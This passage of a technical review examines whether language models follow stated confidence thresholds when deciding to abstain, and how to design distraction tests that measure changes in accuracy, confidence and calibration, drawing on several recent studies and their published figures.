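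For the last column, Wang and colleagues ignored the models' decisions and accepted an answer only if its stated confidence reached the threshold. This raised every model's score on Humanity's Last Exam, but all ten scores remained below zero, so always abstaining would have scored higher. On GPQA Diamond, where the models were more accurate, the same procedure raised GPT-5 mini's average over all penalties from 0.25 to 0.32. On GSM8K, it lowered GPT-5 nano's average from 0.434 to 0.425 because that model was underconfident and the threshold rejected many correct answers.

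The prompt asked for the model's "best answer", which may have discouraged abstaining. Wang and colleagues also tried a version that told the model to use its confidence to decide, and to abstain if it was not confident enough. Abstention, regret and consistency hardly changed, but that version still asked for the best answer.

Zong and colleagues tested rewards as well as penalties, by announcing payoffs to GPT-5 mini on questions from PopQA. In this table, the withheld answers are the model's forced guesses after abstaining, the implied threshold comes from the three payoffs, and the abstention rate is worked out from the published error rates:

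| Right | Wrong | Abstain | Implied threshold | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers withheld | Abstention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | +0.4 | 0.70 | 48% | 10% | 31% |
| +100 | −1 | +0.4 | 0.01 | 40% | 6% | 25% |
| +1 | −100 | +0.4 | 0.99 | 47% | 9% | 31% |
| +1 | −1 | +40 | Never answer | 78% | 32% | 57% |

Raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100 had no visible effect, although it raises the confidence threshold for answering from 0.70 to 0.99. Raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40, forty times the reward for a correct answer, nearly doubled abstention, but the model still answered 43% of the questions.

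Zong and colleagues conclude that the model is far more sensitive to the reward for abstaining than to the penalty for errors. But the comparison is uneven, because a reward of 40 makes abstaining better than even a correct answer, while a penalty of 100 still makes answering worthwhile when the model is nearly certain. A penalty of 11 and an abstention reward of 0.9 would be a fairer pair, since each sets the confidence threshold for answering at 0.95 when the other payoffs stay the same.

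Other parts of the prompt also affected how often GPT-5 mini answered, and the request for a confidence number had a larger effect than the payoffs. The full I-CALM prompt includes payoffs, a request for a confidence number and five principles such as truthfulness and humility. With all three, the model answered 56% of the questions. It answered 76% without the payoffs, 68% without the principles and only 25% without the request for a confidence number. An evaluator who asks for confidence at one threshold but not at another could therefore mistake the effect of the request for an effect of the threshold.

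### GPT-4o's threshold

Kumaran and colleagues found a much clearer response when they told the models which confidence threshold to use. They did this in the last phase of a four-phase experiment. The first two phases were the forced-answer and free passes with GPT-4o, and in the third they altered Gemma 3 27B's internal activity.

The free pass had no stated threshold, so the researchers estimated one from GPT-4o's behavior. They fitted a curve relating the chance of abstaining to the model's confidence in its forced answer. They measured confidence by token probability and corrected it with temperature scaling. GPT-4o abstained half the time at a confidence of about 77%. The change around that point was gradual, and an extra 10 percentage points of confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 points.

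This 77% depends on the prompt's false warning that some questions might have no correct option. The forced-answer pass did not include that warning. If the warning led GPT-4o to believe that one question in five had no correct option, an answer with 77% confidence in the forced-answer pass would have only a 62% chance of being right in the second pass (0.8 × 0.77). The prompt also included the advice that it was better to be safe than sorry, which suggests a large penalty for errors but doesn't specify its size.

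The warning weakens the finding that confidence predicts which questions GPT-4o declines less, because every question included the warning. But the prompt also told the model to abstain if it saw no clearly correct answer. The free pass is therefore stronger evidence that GPT-4o can act on its confidence when told to than that it would do so without being told.

In the third phase, altering Gemma's activity moved its abstention rate far above or below the usual 28.2%, but changed the accuracy of its answers much less. Its answers were 59.2% accurate when it answered a third of the questions and 53.7% accurate when it answered 93%. The intervention therefore mostly changed how many questions Gemma answered and did little to improve its choice of which ones to answer.

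Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence and 26% to a change in the rule that turns confidence into decisions. The 67% probably overstates the role of confidence in the answer, because their measure of the shift includes the probability of the abstain option. A model that picks its most probable option abstains exactly when the abstain option has the highest probability, so the measure is close to being the decision itself.

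The fourth phase is the direct test of a changed rule. The prompt told the model to rate its confidence silently from 0 to 100, to answer if the rating was above T, and otherwise to choose option 5. T went from 0 to 100 in steps of 10, and GPT-4o abstained more as it rose. According to the fitted curve, the threshold at which GPT-4o abstained half the time was

1.80 × confidence − 97.6

with both quantities in percent. The 1.80 is the scale and the −97.6 is the shift. A compliant model would have a scale of 1 and a shift of 0, so that it became indifferent when the threshold equalled its confidence. For GPT-4o the curve gives:

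| Confidence | Threshold at which a compliant model is indifferent | Threshold at which GPT-4o is indifferent |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 82% |
| 80% | 80% | 46% |
| 60% | 60% | 10% |

GPT-4o was much too cautious, especially at moderate confidence, and its chance of abstaining rose only gradually with the threshold. For an answer with 80% confidence, the fitted chance of abstaining was 18% at a threshold of 0%, 53% at 50% and 80% at 90%. A model that followed the rule would never abstain on that answer at thresholds below 80% and would always abstain at thresholds above it.

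*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* reports that GPT-4o declined 47% of the questions at a threshold of 10%. A compliant model would have declined none, because the most probable of four options has at least a 25% chance of being right. The prompt may have encouraged declining by describing that choice, option 5, as a request for advice from an "oracle" model, since asking an expert for help is more attractive than giving up on a question.

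The other models weighted confidence differently, with a scale of 1.49 for Qwen 80B, 1.05 for DeepSeek and 0.66 for Gemma. A model can weight its confidence correctly and still abstain far too often or too rarely, so DeepSeek's scale near 1 doesn't by itself show that it complied.

Gemma's result also depends on how the researchers chose its prompt. With the prompt used for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, and on 34.4% above that. The threshold had no statistically significant effect. The researchers then had Gemini 2.5 Pro write 20 paraphrases of the prompt and used the one with the highest abstention rate at a threshold of 100%. With that paraphrase, Gemma declined every question at that threshold.

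Thirteen of the 20 paraphrases produced more than 80% abstention at that threshold, so the chosen prompt was not an exception. But choosing a prompt for high abstention where abstention should be highest makes the test more likely to find that the model responds to the threshold. The result shows that Gemma can respond to a threshold under a suitable prompt, and the first prompt's failure is equally good evidence that it may not when nobody has tuned the wording. Excluding Llama 3.1 70B because it rarely abstained biased the test in the same direction, since ignoring the option to abstain is a failure on the behavior being tested. Publishing the results for every paraphrase and for the excluded model would show how widely the finding holds.

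### Naming the reply and raising the threshold

Kalai and colleagues tested their proposal to state the threshold in the prompt. They told the model to abstain if its probability of being correct was below t, and gave t points for an abstention instead of penalizing errors. According to *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, the four frontier models in this case study abstained more as the threshold rose. All four still scored below the always-abstain baseline at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, so they did not abstain often enough.

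In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Dongsun Moon used the same rule to separate the effect of the number from the effect of mentioning abstention. The main test covered 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters: OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3, each at three stages of training. On 500 questions from TriviaQA and PopQA, Moon varied the threshold and, separately, added a line telling the model to reply only with its answer or with "I abstain". Abstention rates in percent were:

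| Models | "I abstain" line | No rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the 12 versions | No | 4 | 24 | 20 | 19 |
| Mean of the 12 versions | Yes | 54 | 93 | 91 | 92 |
| Qwen3-14B | No | 7 | 19 | 17 | 19 |
| Qwen3-14B | Yes | 42 | 63 | 66 | 66 |
| Phi-4 | No | 6 | 17 | 16 | 14 |
| Phi-4 | Yes | 18 | 38 | 40 | 41 |

At a threshold of 0.75, adding the extra line raised mean abstention from 20% to 91%. With the line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered mean abstention by 0.8 percentage points. An evaluator who compared only a prompt with neither the rule nor the line to a prompt with both might have concluded that the models were following the threshold.

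Abstention had little room to rise above 93%. But Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 had plenty of room, and their abstention rates rose by only 3.4 and 2.6 points. The small models' constant abstention rate of about 90% could also mean that they were following the rule, if they believed that almost every answer had less than a 50% chance of being right. This is conceivable for the final version of OLMo 3, which declined 483 of the 500 questions at a threshold of 0.5, because its forced answers to those questions were right only 32% of the time.

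That explanation does not hold without the "I abstain" line, because abstention then fell by 5.5 points as the threshold rose from 0.5 to 0.9. Without the line, versions failed the monotonicity check over five thresholds on an average of 13.5% of the questions, with a range from 1.4% to 40.1%. With the line, no version failed on more than 7.6%.

The number of failures depends on how the grader recognizes abstentions. Without the line, many replies declined to answer only implicitly, and a language model had to judge whether they counted as abstentions. When Moon counted only abstentions declared in the first sentence, the failure rate was between 32% and 54% for the OLMo 3 versions but at most 2.3% for the other models. The inconsistency is therefore well established for OLMo 3 but doubtful for the other models.

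Changes in wording that should have made no difference affected abstention more than changes in the threshold did. At a threshold of 0.75, the model abstained 20% of the time under the original wording and 24% when the same rule was expressed as points with a penalty of 3. Two other paraphrases gave 35% and 10%, and adding a request to keep the reply to a few words gave 9%. The highest rate among these variants, 55%, came from a prompt that gave no threshold and just told the model to say "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer.

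A model might ignore the threshold because it has no usable estimate of its own accuracy. To test this, Moon supplied the estimate in the prompt. Moon showed the model its own answer, a stated probability that the answer was correct, and the threshold, then asked whether to give the answer or abstain. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should switch the decision from answering to abstaining when the stated probability is between 60% and 85%, and should leave it unchanged at 20%, 40% and 95%.

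Moon's responsiveness score is the average fall in the chance of answering where the decision should switch, minus the average fall where it shouldn't. A model that follows the threshold exactly scores 1, and one that ignores it scores 0. The 12 versions averaged 0.037. The Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 versions gave their own P(True) about as much weight as the stated probability, so they may have partly discounted the stated probability. OLMo 3 relied heavily on the stated probability, so its low responsiveness is more likely due to a failure to apply the threshold.

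The models did somewhat better, averaging 0.18, when the prompt left out the question and answer and posed only the abstract choice. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 even with its own answer present, and Phi-4 scored 0.31. Yet in the ordinary test they barely responded to the threshold, so a model that can compare two stated numbers won't necessarily do so when it answers a question.

### Applying the threshold outside the model

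A program, rather than the model, can apply the threshold, as in the last column of the RiskEval table. Coverage then never increases as the threshold rises, because the confidence for each answer stays fixed. The score depends on how well that confidence estimates the chance that the answer is right.

Moon took each model's forced answer and its P(True), and converted P(True) into a probability with isotonic regression on graded answers. The program gave the answer only if this probability exceeded the threshold. The table compares this with the models' own decisions when the prompt included the "I abstain" line, averaged over the 12 versions. Scores are points per question with a penalty of t/(1 − t):

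| Threshold | Coverage, own decisions | Coverage, outside threshold | Score, own decisions | Score, outside threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 46% | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| 0.75 | 9% | 17% | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 8% | 4% | −0.05 | 0.01 |

The outside threshold was clearly better than the models' own decisions at 0.5, slightly better at 0.9, and not distinguishable from them at 0.75. The gain at 0.5 probably came from answering many more questions. When Moon compared the two methods at the same coverage, P(True) didn't clearly choose better questions to answer than the models did.

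These results rely on graded answers to the same 500 questions, although Moon fitted the conversion for each question only on the others. When Moon fitted the conversion on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, the program answered 29% of the questions at a threshold of 0.75. It scored lower than always abstaining would have, and about 0.28 points per question below the models' own decisions. When Moon fitted the conversion on PopQA and applied it to TriviaQA, the program was too cautious but still beat the models' own decisions by about 0.21 points at a threshold of 0.5.

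This is probably because PopQA's facts are more obscure, so an answer with the same P(True) is less likely to be correct there than on the other set. Setting an outside threshold therefore requires graded answers to questions like those it will be used on. Using P(True) without any conversion also failed, with a score of about −0.40 at a threshold of 0.75.

Moon trained OLMo 3 to follow thresholds by abstaining according to converted P(True) at 0.5 and 0.9. The trained model answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered more. A version trained at four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, with 64% at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. But in both versions, asking for a short reply raised coverage at 0.75 to more than 90%. This small change undid the training because the models had learned to abstain in response to a particular prompt.

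### Why the studies seem to disagree

GPT-4o and the four frontier models in Kalai and colleagues' case study responded to a stated threshold. The models in RiskEval and Moon's study hardly responded, and GPT-5 mini responded to one payoff but not another. Some of this conflict arises because the studies tested different things. GPT-4o's free pass tested whether it used its confidence to decide when to abstain, while RiskEval tested whether models adjusted their cut-off. A model that always abstains below 77% confidence, whatever the prompt says, bases its abstentions entirely on its confidence, but they will stay the same when the threshold rises from 0.8 to 0.95.

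The range of thresholds doesn't explain the rest of the difference between the studies' results. Kumaran and colleagues varied the threshold from 0 to 100%, while Moon's main comparison covered only 50 to 90%. But GPT-4o's fitted curve predicts that raising the threshold over that narrower range would still increase its chance of abstaining on an answer with 80% confidence by 27 percentage points. The penalties in RiskEval corresponded to thresholds across almost the whole range and still had little effect.

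A penalty is harder for a model to use than a threshold, because the model has to work out that a penalty of 10 means a threshold of 0.91. This may have contributed to the weak response in RiskEval. But Moon's models didn't respond when the prompt gave the threshold directly, and putting the rule in points barely changed how often they abstained. It may matter more that Kumaran and colleagues spelled out the steps of rating, comparing and then answering. Moon cites an earlier study, *Answer, refuse, or guess?* (2025), in which models made better choices when the researchers split the decision into answering, estimating confidence and working out the expected score.

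The question format seems to affect models' abstention rate more than their response to the threshold. In a multiple-choice test, abstaining is as easy as choosing any other number. In free text, the model has to know which reply counts as abstaining, which Moon's "I abstain" line specified. Adding that line greatly increased abstention but did not make the models follow the threshold.

Differences between models probably matter most in explaining why Moon's results differ from those of Kalai and colleagues, because both used the same rule. On SimpleQA Verified, none of the final versions of Moon's four main models abstained detectably more at 0.9 than at 0.75, while the frontier models did. Neither size nor recency alone can explain this difference. Two open models with 32 billion parameters also barely changed how often they abstained, and Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini didn't respond to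 the penalties in RiskEval, although both are newer than GPT-4o.

Prompt selection accounts for at least part of Gemma's response. The untrue warning probably increased abstention in the free pass, but it did not appear in the prompts with stated thresholds, so it can't explain why GPT-4o's abstentions rose with the threshold.

None of these studies tested GPT-4o with the RiskEval prompt, or the RiskEval models with the step-by-step threshold prompt. Running both prompts on both sets of models, with the same questions and a fixed abstention reply, would show how much of the disagreement comes from the models and how much from the instructions.

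## Designing a distraction test

In a distraction test, the evaluator adds irrelevant or misleading material to a question and keeps everything else the same, including the correct answer and the scoring rule. If the added material makes the model less accurate, its confidence should fall too, and it should abstain more often when it is allowed to.

### Wrong options and distracting text

Researchers use the word "distractor" for two things. In multiple-choice tests it usually means a wrong option. Elsewhere it means irrelevant or misleading text added to a question. The two can have opposite effects on accuracy. Unlike adding distracting text, turning an open question into a multiple-choice one shows the model the correct answer along with the wrong options, so the question may become easier.

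The table shows four kinds of distracting text for the question "Which planet has the shortest day?", to which the answer is Jupiter:

| Kind | Example | Sound response |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant fact | "Saturn's rings are mostly water ice." | Same answer, same confidence, same decision |
| False assertion | "An astronomer confirms that the answer is Saturn." | Lower confidence if the source is credible |
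| Suggestive question | "Have you considered Saturn?" | Little or no change |
| Corrupted evidence | A table giving Jupiter's day as 11.9 hours instead of 9.9 | Lower confidence if the table seems reliable |

*CaliDist* (2026), which describes a method for correcting confidence, uses three similar styles: authoritative assertions, probes that suggest other answers, and samples with misleading cues inserted.

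Irrelevant facts are the easiest distraction to score because they give the model no reason to change its answer or confidence. A suggestive question makes no claim, but it may justify some doubt if it includes a plausible answer that the model had overlooked.

Contrary evidence is harder to score because a sensible model should take it into account. Suppose a model is 80% sure that the answer is Jupiter and gives Saturn the other 20%. It then reads a claim that the answer is Saturn, from a source that picks the right one of the two planets with probability r. The odds in favor of Jupiter should become

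(0.8/0.2) × (1 − r)/r

If the source is no better than a coin toss, the model should stay 80% sure of Jupiter. If the source is right 70% of the time, confidence in Jupiter should fall to 63%. If it is right 95% of the time, confidence should fall to 17%, and the model should switch to Saturn even though Jupiter is correct. A model that started out 99% sure of Jupiter should still be 98% sure after hearing from the source that is right 70% of the time.

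An evaluator can't say how far confidence should fall without knowing how reliable the source is. One solution is to state the source's reliability in the prompt and make the statement true. For example, the evaluator could tell the model that the source is right 70% of the time and make its assertions true on 70% of the questions. Confidence in Jupiter should then rise to 90% when the source says Jupiter and fall to 63% when it says Saturn. The true assertions also help to identify a model that becomes less confident whenever the prompt contains a second opinion, even one that agrees with the model's own.

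When the evidence is corrupted, the instructions can change which answer is correct. If the evaluator tells the model to answer from the table, Saturn is correct, because its day of about 10.7 hours is now the shortest listed. The evaluator should instead ask for the true answer and check that the added material hasn't made the question ambiguous.

### Three versions of each question

The evaluator needs at least three versions of every question:

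| Version | Change | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | Ordinary accuracy, confidence and abstention |
| Control | Harmless rewording, or neutral text as long as the distraction | The effect of wording or length |
| Distracted | Distracting text | The combined effect of the added length and its content |

The model takes each version in a forced-answer pass and a free pass, which makes six runs. Each reply needs a new conversation so that the model can't see its earlier answers. The confidence question, the order of any options and the position of the extra text should stay the same.

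Comparing the distracted version with a control of the same length shows the effect of the content. Suppose a model gets 13 of 20 questions right when they are clean, 12 when they are padded with neutral text and 9 when they contain distracting text. One of the four lost answers may be due to length and three to the content. The neutral text can't contain anything that resembles an answer. For the planet question, it could say that the question comes from a quiz with several rounds. A remark about Saturn's rings would be a poor control because it names a rival answer.

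Using the same questions in every version also makes the comparison more precise. If a model answers twenty questions and loses four right answers while gaining none, its accuracy falls by 0.20, with a standard error of 0.09. If two separate sets of twenty questions had given the same accuracies, the standard error would be 0.15. The advantage disappears when many answers change in both directions. If the model loses eight right answers and gains four, the fall is still 0.20, but its standard error is 0.17. Evaluators should therefore publish both the difference in accuracy and the number of answers that changed in each direction. They should also keep all versions of a question together when they bootstrap.

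Using only the questions that the model got right in the clean version exaggerates the effect of distraction. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly. It will get about 50 right, and if it retakes those 50 without any distraction, it will get about 25 right. Accuracy falls from 100% to about 50% purely because the evaluator selected lucky answers. Including every question avoids this, and running the clean version twice shows how many answers change by chance.

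The evaluator should also choose the distracting text without looking at the tested model's answers. Keeping only the texts that fooled the model could make even a calibrated model look overconfident. The choice of questions may have had a similar effect on Humanity's Last Exam. Developing the texts on other questions or with a different model is safer.

### How much harmless rewording matters

Even trivial changes in wording can change a model's answers. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 1,000 questions from each of four sets, including TriviaQA and PopQA. They varied only the instruction, using ten versions such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". The models always output the most probable next token, so random sampling couldn't have caused the answers to change.

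The share of instructions that led to the same answer as the default one averaged from 64% on PopQA to 88% on TriviaQA. These shares appear to include the default instruction, which always agrees with itself. Excluding it, 14% to 40% of the instructions changed the answer. Some of these changes probably replaced one wrong answer with another, which wouldn't affect accuracy. Even so, an evaluator with no rewording control could mistake many of them for effects of distraction.

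Xia and colleagues also measured how much confidence changed when the answer stayed the same:

robustness = 1 − average standard deviation of confidence across instructions

They calculated the standard deviation for each question, using only the instructions that gave the same answer as the default, then averaged over questions. Robustness was 0.98 to 0.99 for stated confidence and 0.93 to 0.95 for P(True), depending on the question set. It was lowest, at 0.86 to 0.92, for a classifier that reads the model's internal state at the end of its answer.

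A high average can hide large changes on a few questions. When asked which element has the symbol Ti, a Mistral model with 123 billion parameters gave equivalent answers under all ten instructions, but its stated confidence was 1 under five of them and 0 under the other five, a standard deviation of 0.5. If confidence varied this much on 2% of questions and not at all on the rest, robustness would still be 0.99. So it helps to also publish the share of questions on which confidence changed by more than, say, 0.2.

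A model can have high robustness even when its confidence is inaccurate. A model that always reports 0.95 has a robustness of 1 and would appear unaffected by any distraction, no matter how many errors it caused.

Changing the confidence question affected stated confidence more than changing the instruction for answering. Xia and colleagues asked for confidence in seven ways, with different numerical scales, words such as "certainty" and "probability", and a list of verbal expressions. The average standard deviation of stated confidence was 0.087 across these versions, compared with 0.014 across the instructions for answering. Part of the difference may come from converting words into numbers, since the researchers counted "Almost certain" as 0.95, for example. The confidence question should therefore have the same wording in the clean, control and distracted versions.

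How confidence is measured matters too, because distraction may change the answer, and some methods give nearly the same confidence whichever answer they rate. To measure this, Xia and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and grouped those with the same meaning. They then calculated how much more confidence differed between the largest and smallest groups than within the largest one. The difference was zero for a classifier that takes only the question as input, only 0.03 to 0.08 for stated confidence, and 0.18 to 0.28 for P(True).

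If distracting text changes an answer from Jupiter to Saturn, an insensitive method may give the new answer nearly the same confidence as the old one. P(True) is more likely to change with the answer, but it also varies more under harmless rewording. Measuring confidence with both methods would show whether a lack of change comes from the model or from the method. The sensitivity measure ignores direction, so a method that gives wrong answers more confidence than right ones could score well. Evaluators still need correctness labels to tell whether a change in confidence was an improvement.

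These results cover different instructions for short factual questions in English. They don't show how much answers change when an evaluator rewords or lengthens the question itself, so each distraction test needs its own control to measure that.

### The twenty questions with distracting text

Suppose the model from the twenty-question example sees the same questions with irrelevant facts added. It reports the same confidence for each question as before, but gets fewer right:

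| Confidence report | Answers | Correct when clean | Correct when distracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 7 | 5 |
| 0.7 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 0.3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

The forced-answer pass gives the first six measures in the next table. In the free pass, the model again declines the four questions at 0.3.

| Measure | Clean | Distracted |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| Mean confidence | 0.72 | 0.72 |
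| Confidence–accuracy gap | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| ECE | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| AUROC | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Coverage | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy on answered questions | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Score per question at a threshold of 0.5 | 0.30 | 0 |

The gap rises by as much as accuracy falls, because mean confidence doesn't change. ECE rises by less, from 0.15 to 0.27, because part of the clean ECE came from underconfidence at 0.3. Accuracy at that level has dropped from 0.50 to 0.25, which is close to the reported confidence. The model is now overconfident at every level, though only slightly at 0.3, so its ECE equals its gap.

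AUROC would not detect the problem, because accuracy has fallen at all three levels and the reports still rank right answers above wrong ones about as well as before. Coverage would not detect it either, because the model still answers sixteen questions. But eight of those answers are now wrong instead of five, so the model's score at a threshold of 0.5 falls to that of the always-abstain baseline.

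The lower accuracy alone would produce almost all of the rise in ECE. Reweighting the clean answers to 45% accuracy, as Yang and colleagues do when they compare models, gives an ECE of 0.26. But the model answered the same questions less accurately and its confidence did not reflect the drop. A distraction test should detect that failure, and removing the effect of accuracy would hide it.

A model that lowered every confidence report by 0.2 when distracted would have done better. Its confidence levels would be 0.7, 0.5 and 0.1, its gap would stay at 0.07 and its ECE would be 0.13. Its accuracy would be just as low, but its lower confidence would give users some warning. Resisting distraction and noticing its effects are separate abilities, so the evaluator should publish the change in accuracy next to the change in confidence.

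Twenty questions are too few to establish any of this. Four answers might change from right to wrong and none the other way, but if both directions were equally likely, all four changes would go the same way one time in eight. With 200 questions and the same proportions, all 40 changes would go the same way, which chance could not plausibly explain.

### Adding options to an open question

*Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) shows why it matters to separate wrong options from distracting text. The study tested nine models on open questions and on multiple-choice versions of the same questions. It used 4,326 questions from SimpleQA, 1,000 from TriviaQA, and 2,922 from FaVIQ, which is based on questions people really asked. Each multiple-choice version contained the correct answer and three wrong options written by GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The prompts for both formats asked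 for a confidence number from 0 to 100.

When given answer options, GPT-4o's accuracy on SimpleQA rose from 35% to 73%, and its ECE fell from 0.450 to 0.037. All nine models became more accurate on all three sets. Psychologists have found that people become less overconfident when they consider alternative answers, and Chhikara wanted to know whether plausible wrong answers would do the same for language models. But the design can't isolate the effect of the wrong answers, because the options also included the correct answer and the models were told so.

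A list of four options can raise a model's accuracy without making it any better at judging its answers. The model can guess, with a 25% chance of being right. If GPT-4o had guessed at random on every question it didn't get right in the open version, its accuracy would have risen by 16 points; it actually rose by 38. The list can also leave out the wrong answer the model would otherwise give. When asked who won a certain award in 2010, one of the models answered "Geoffrey Hinton" with 93% confidence, but the correct answer was Michio Sugeno. If Hinton isn't among the options, the model can't repeat that error.

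Guessing also explains much of the improvement in the weakest models. Chhikara reports relative accuracy gains of up to 460% in the abstract, but the results include a gain of 819% for an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. That gain is so large partly because the model started at only 4.8% accuracy. It reached 44.0%, and random guessing on the questions it had failed would have taken it to about 29%.

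Most of the fall in GPT-4o's ECE came from higher accuracy. ECE is at least as large as the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, so GPT-4o's mean confidence was at most 0.80 in the open version (0.35 + 0.45) and at least 0.70 in the multiple-choice version (0.73 − 0.04). Mean confidence therefore fell by at most 0.10, while accuracy rose by 0.38. The limit would be 0.13 if the open-version ECE left out questions that GPT-4o didn't attempt. Seeing the alternatives may have made GPT-4o somewhat less confident, but that can explain only a small part of the improvement.

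On TriviaQA, the easiest set, GPT-4o's ECE rose slightly, from 0.071 to 0.083, although its accuracy rose from 90% to 96%. Confidence can't exceed 1, so a model that is right 95.6% of the time can't be overconfident by more than 0.044 on average. At least some of the 0.083 must therefore be underconfidence, and probably most of it is. The prompt for open questions may have encouraged low numbers, because its examples gave a confidence of only 91 for Paris as the capital of France. Chhikara suggests instead that the options inflated the model's confidence. Reporting overconfidence and underconfidence separately would show how much each contributes to the error.

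The difficulty of the wrong options also seems to have varied with the type of question. GPT-4o's accuracy on SimpleQA was:

| Type of answer | Open question | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 29% | 83% |
| Place | 44% | 74% |
| Date | 39% | 70% |
| Number | 30% | 62% |

Questions about people went from the hardest type to the easiest. Chhikara attributes this to models confusing people with similar names, which a list helps them tell apart. Alternatively, GPT-4o-mini's wrong names may have been easier to rule out than its wrong dates and numbers. To compare question types, a distraction test needs wrong options whose difficulty is known, for instance from human test-takers.

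### Which models do wrong options harm?

Adding options can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. Chhikara calls such a question harmed, and calls it helped if the answer changes from wrong to right. The published percentages divide harmed questions by all harmed and helped ones. The last column of this table instead divides them by the number of questions that the model got right in the open version, calculated from the accuracy figures for SimpleQA:

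| Model | Harmed | Helped | Harmed, as a share of changed answers | Harmed, as a share of answers right at first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 137 | 1,569 | 8.0% | 9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 109 | 1,644 | 6.2% | 30% |
| Llama 3 70B | 82 | 1,587 | 4.9% | 15% |
| Llama 3 8B | 62 | 1,382 | 4.4% | 30% |

The smaller model in each family loses two to three times as large a share of the answers it first got right as the larger model does. Measuring harmed questions as a share of all changed answers instead makes the larger model look slightly more distractible. This is misleading because a weak model has few right answers to lose and many wrong ones to correct. GPT-4o-mini got only about 366 of the 4,326 questions right in the open version, so harmed questions were bound to be a small part of all its changes.

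The revised version of the paper concludes that smaller models are more susceptible to distraction, reversing an early version's conclusion that larger models are. The revision is based on FaVIQ and TriviaQA, where smaller models had higher harm rates even as a share of changed answers. On FaVIQ, harm as a share of initially correct answers was also higher for GPT-4o-mini (9%) than for GPT-4o (3%).

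The helped counts also seem to leave out questions that a model didn't attempt in the open version. GPT-4o gained about 1,656 right answers on SimpleQA, but the difference between its helped and harmed questions is 1,432. The missing 224 are probably among the 341 or so questions that it hadn't attempted. Leaving them out inflates the harmed share of changed answers, especially for models that often decline. It doesn't affect the harmed share of answers that were right at first.

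Even the 30% figures may overstate the harm from wrong options. A model that gets 5% or 8% of questions right may have got several of them by lucky guessing, and it would miss some of those in a second open run. Chhikara's comparison doesn't include a second open run, so it can't separate these losses from the effect of the options.

The study also provides little evidence about abstention. The share of SimpleQA questions that GPT-4o didn't attempt fell from 7.9% to 0.02% when it was given answer options, but the multiple-choice run was a forced-answer pass because its prompt instructed the models to return an answer from the list.

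An evaluator could isolate the effect of the wrong options by giving four options in both versions and always including the correct one. The clean version could take its wrong options from the answers to unrelated questions of the same type. The distracted version could use wrong answers that other models often give to the same question. Both versions would then show the correct answer and give a 25% chance of guessing it, so a difference in accuracy or confidence would come from how tempting the wrong options are.

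## What distraction does to confidence and abstention

Distracting text usually makes language models less accurate, but the few experiments that measured confidence had mixed results. Irrelevant passages raised confidence, contradictory passages left it about the same, and contrary advice often lowered it too far. None of these results directly concern abstention.

| Distraction | What the results cover |
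|---|---|
| Irrelevant sentences in math problems | Accuracy and length of reasoning |
| Random documents, random chats and misleading text | Accuracy and token entropy |
| Irrelevant or contradictory retrieved passages | Stated confidence, calibration and discrimination |
| Advice from another model | Changed answers, and confidence compared with an ideal observer |

A loss of accuracy is not evidence of worse calibration, because confidence may have fallen with it.

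### Irrelevant and misleading text

A common starting point is *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi et al., 2023), which *CaliDist* cites for the finding that models often change their predictions when given irrelevant but plausible information.

Newer models have the same weakness. *DAGGER* (2026) reports that distracting sentences in math word problems cut the accuracy of Qwen2.5 3B, a small model, from 53.7% to 13.0% on one dataset. Quantities belonging to a related person or thing lowered accuracy the most. Reasoning models lost less, between 14.2 and 19.9 percentage points, but used about five times as many tokens as the others. *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that distracting text also makes models that read images reason for longer and answer less accurately.

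Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, tested seven models on 11 datasets. They added a random document, a random chat history, or a misleading text that a language model had written for the question. These are some of the scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro, in percent:

| Dataset | Clean | Random document | Random chat | Misleading text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultihopRAG (combining several documents) | 84.0 | 81.0 | 82.8 | 33.0 |
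| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 87.7 | 81.3 | 83.3 | 83.2 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 84.4 | 72.0 | 72.0 | 69.8 |
| BBQ (social bias) | 94.0 | 90.0 | 84.0 | 60.5 |
| TauBench (retail customer service) | 74.8 | 70.4 | 40.0 | 25.2 |

Misleading text hardly affected the model's score on competition mathematics but more than halved its score on questions that it had to answer from documents.

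Lee and colleagues report that average scores fell by up to 80%, but they used the harmonic mean, which a single very low score can pull down sharply. The model with the 80% fall, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, scored 0.8% on the retail task with misleading text. Its ordinary mean over the 11 datasets fell from 48.5% to 26.8%, a relative drop of 45%.

The BBQ scores come closest to evidence on abstention, because "unknown" is the correct answer to many BBQ questions. In Lee and colleagues' results, the misleading text lowered the score from 94.0% to 60.5%, while a random document lowered it only to 90.0%, though they present the larger drop as an effect of random text. The scores don't show whether the model chose "unknown" less often or made other mistakes.

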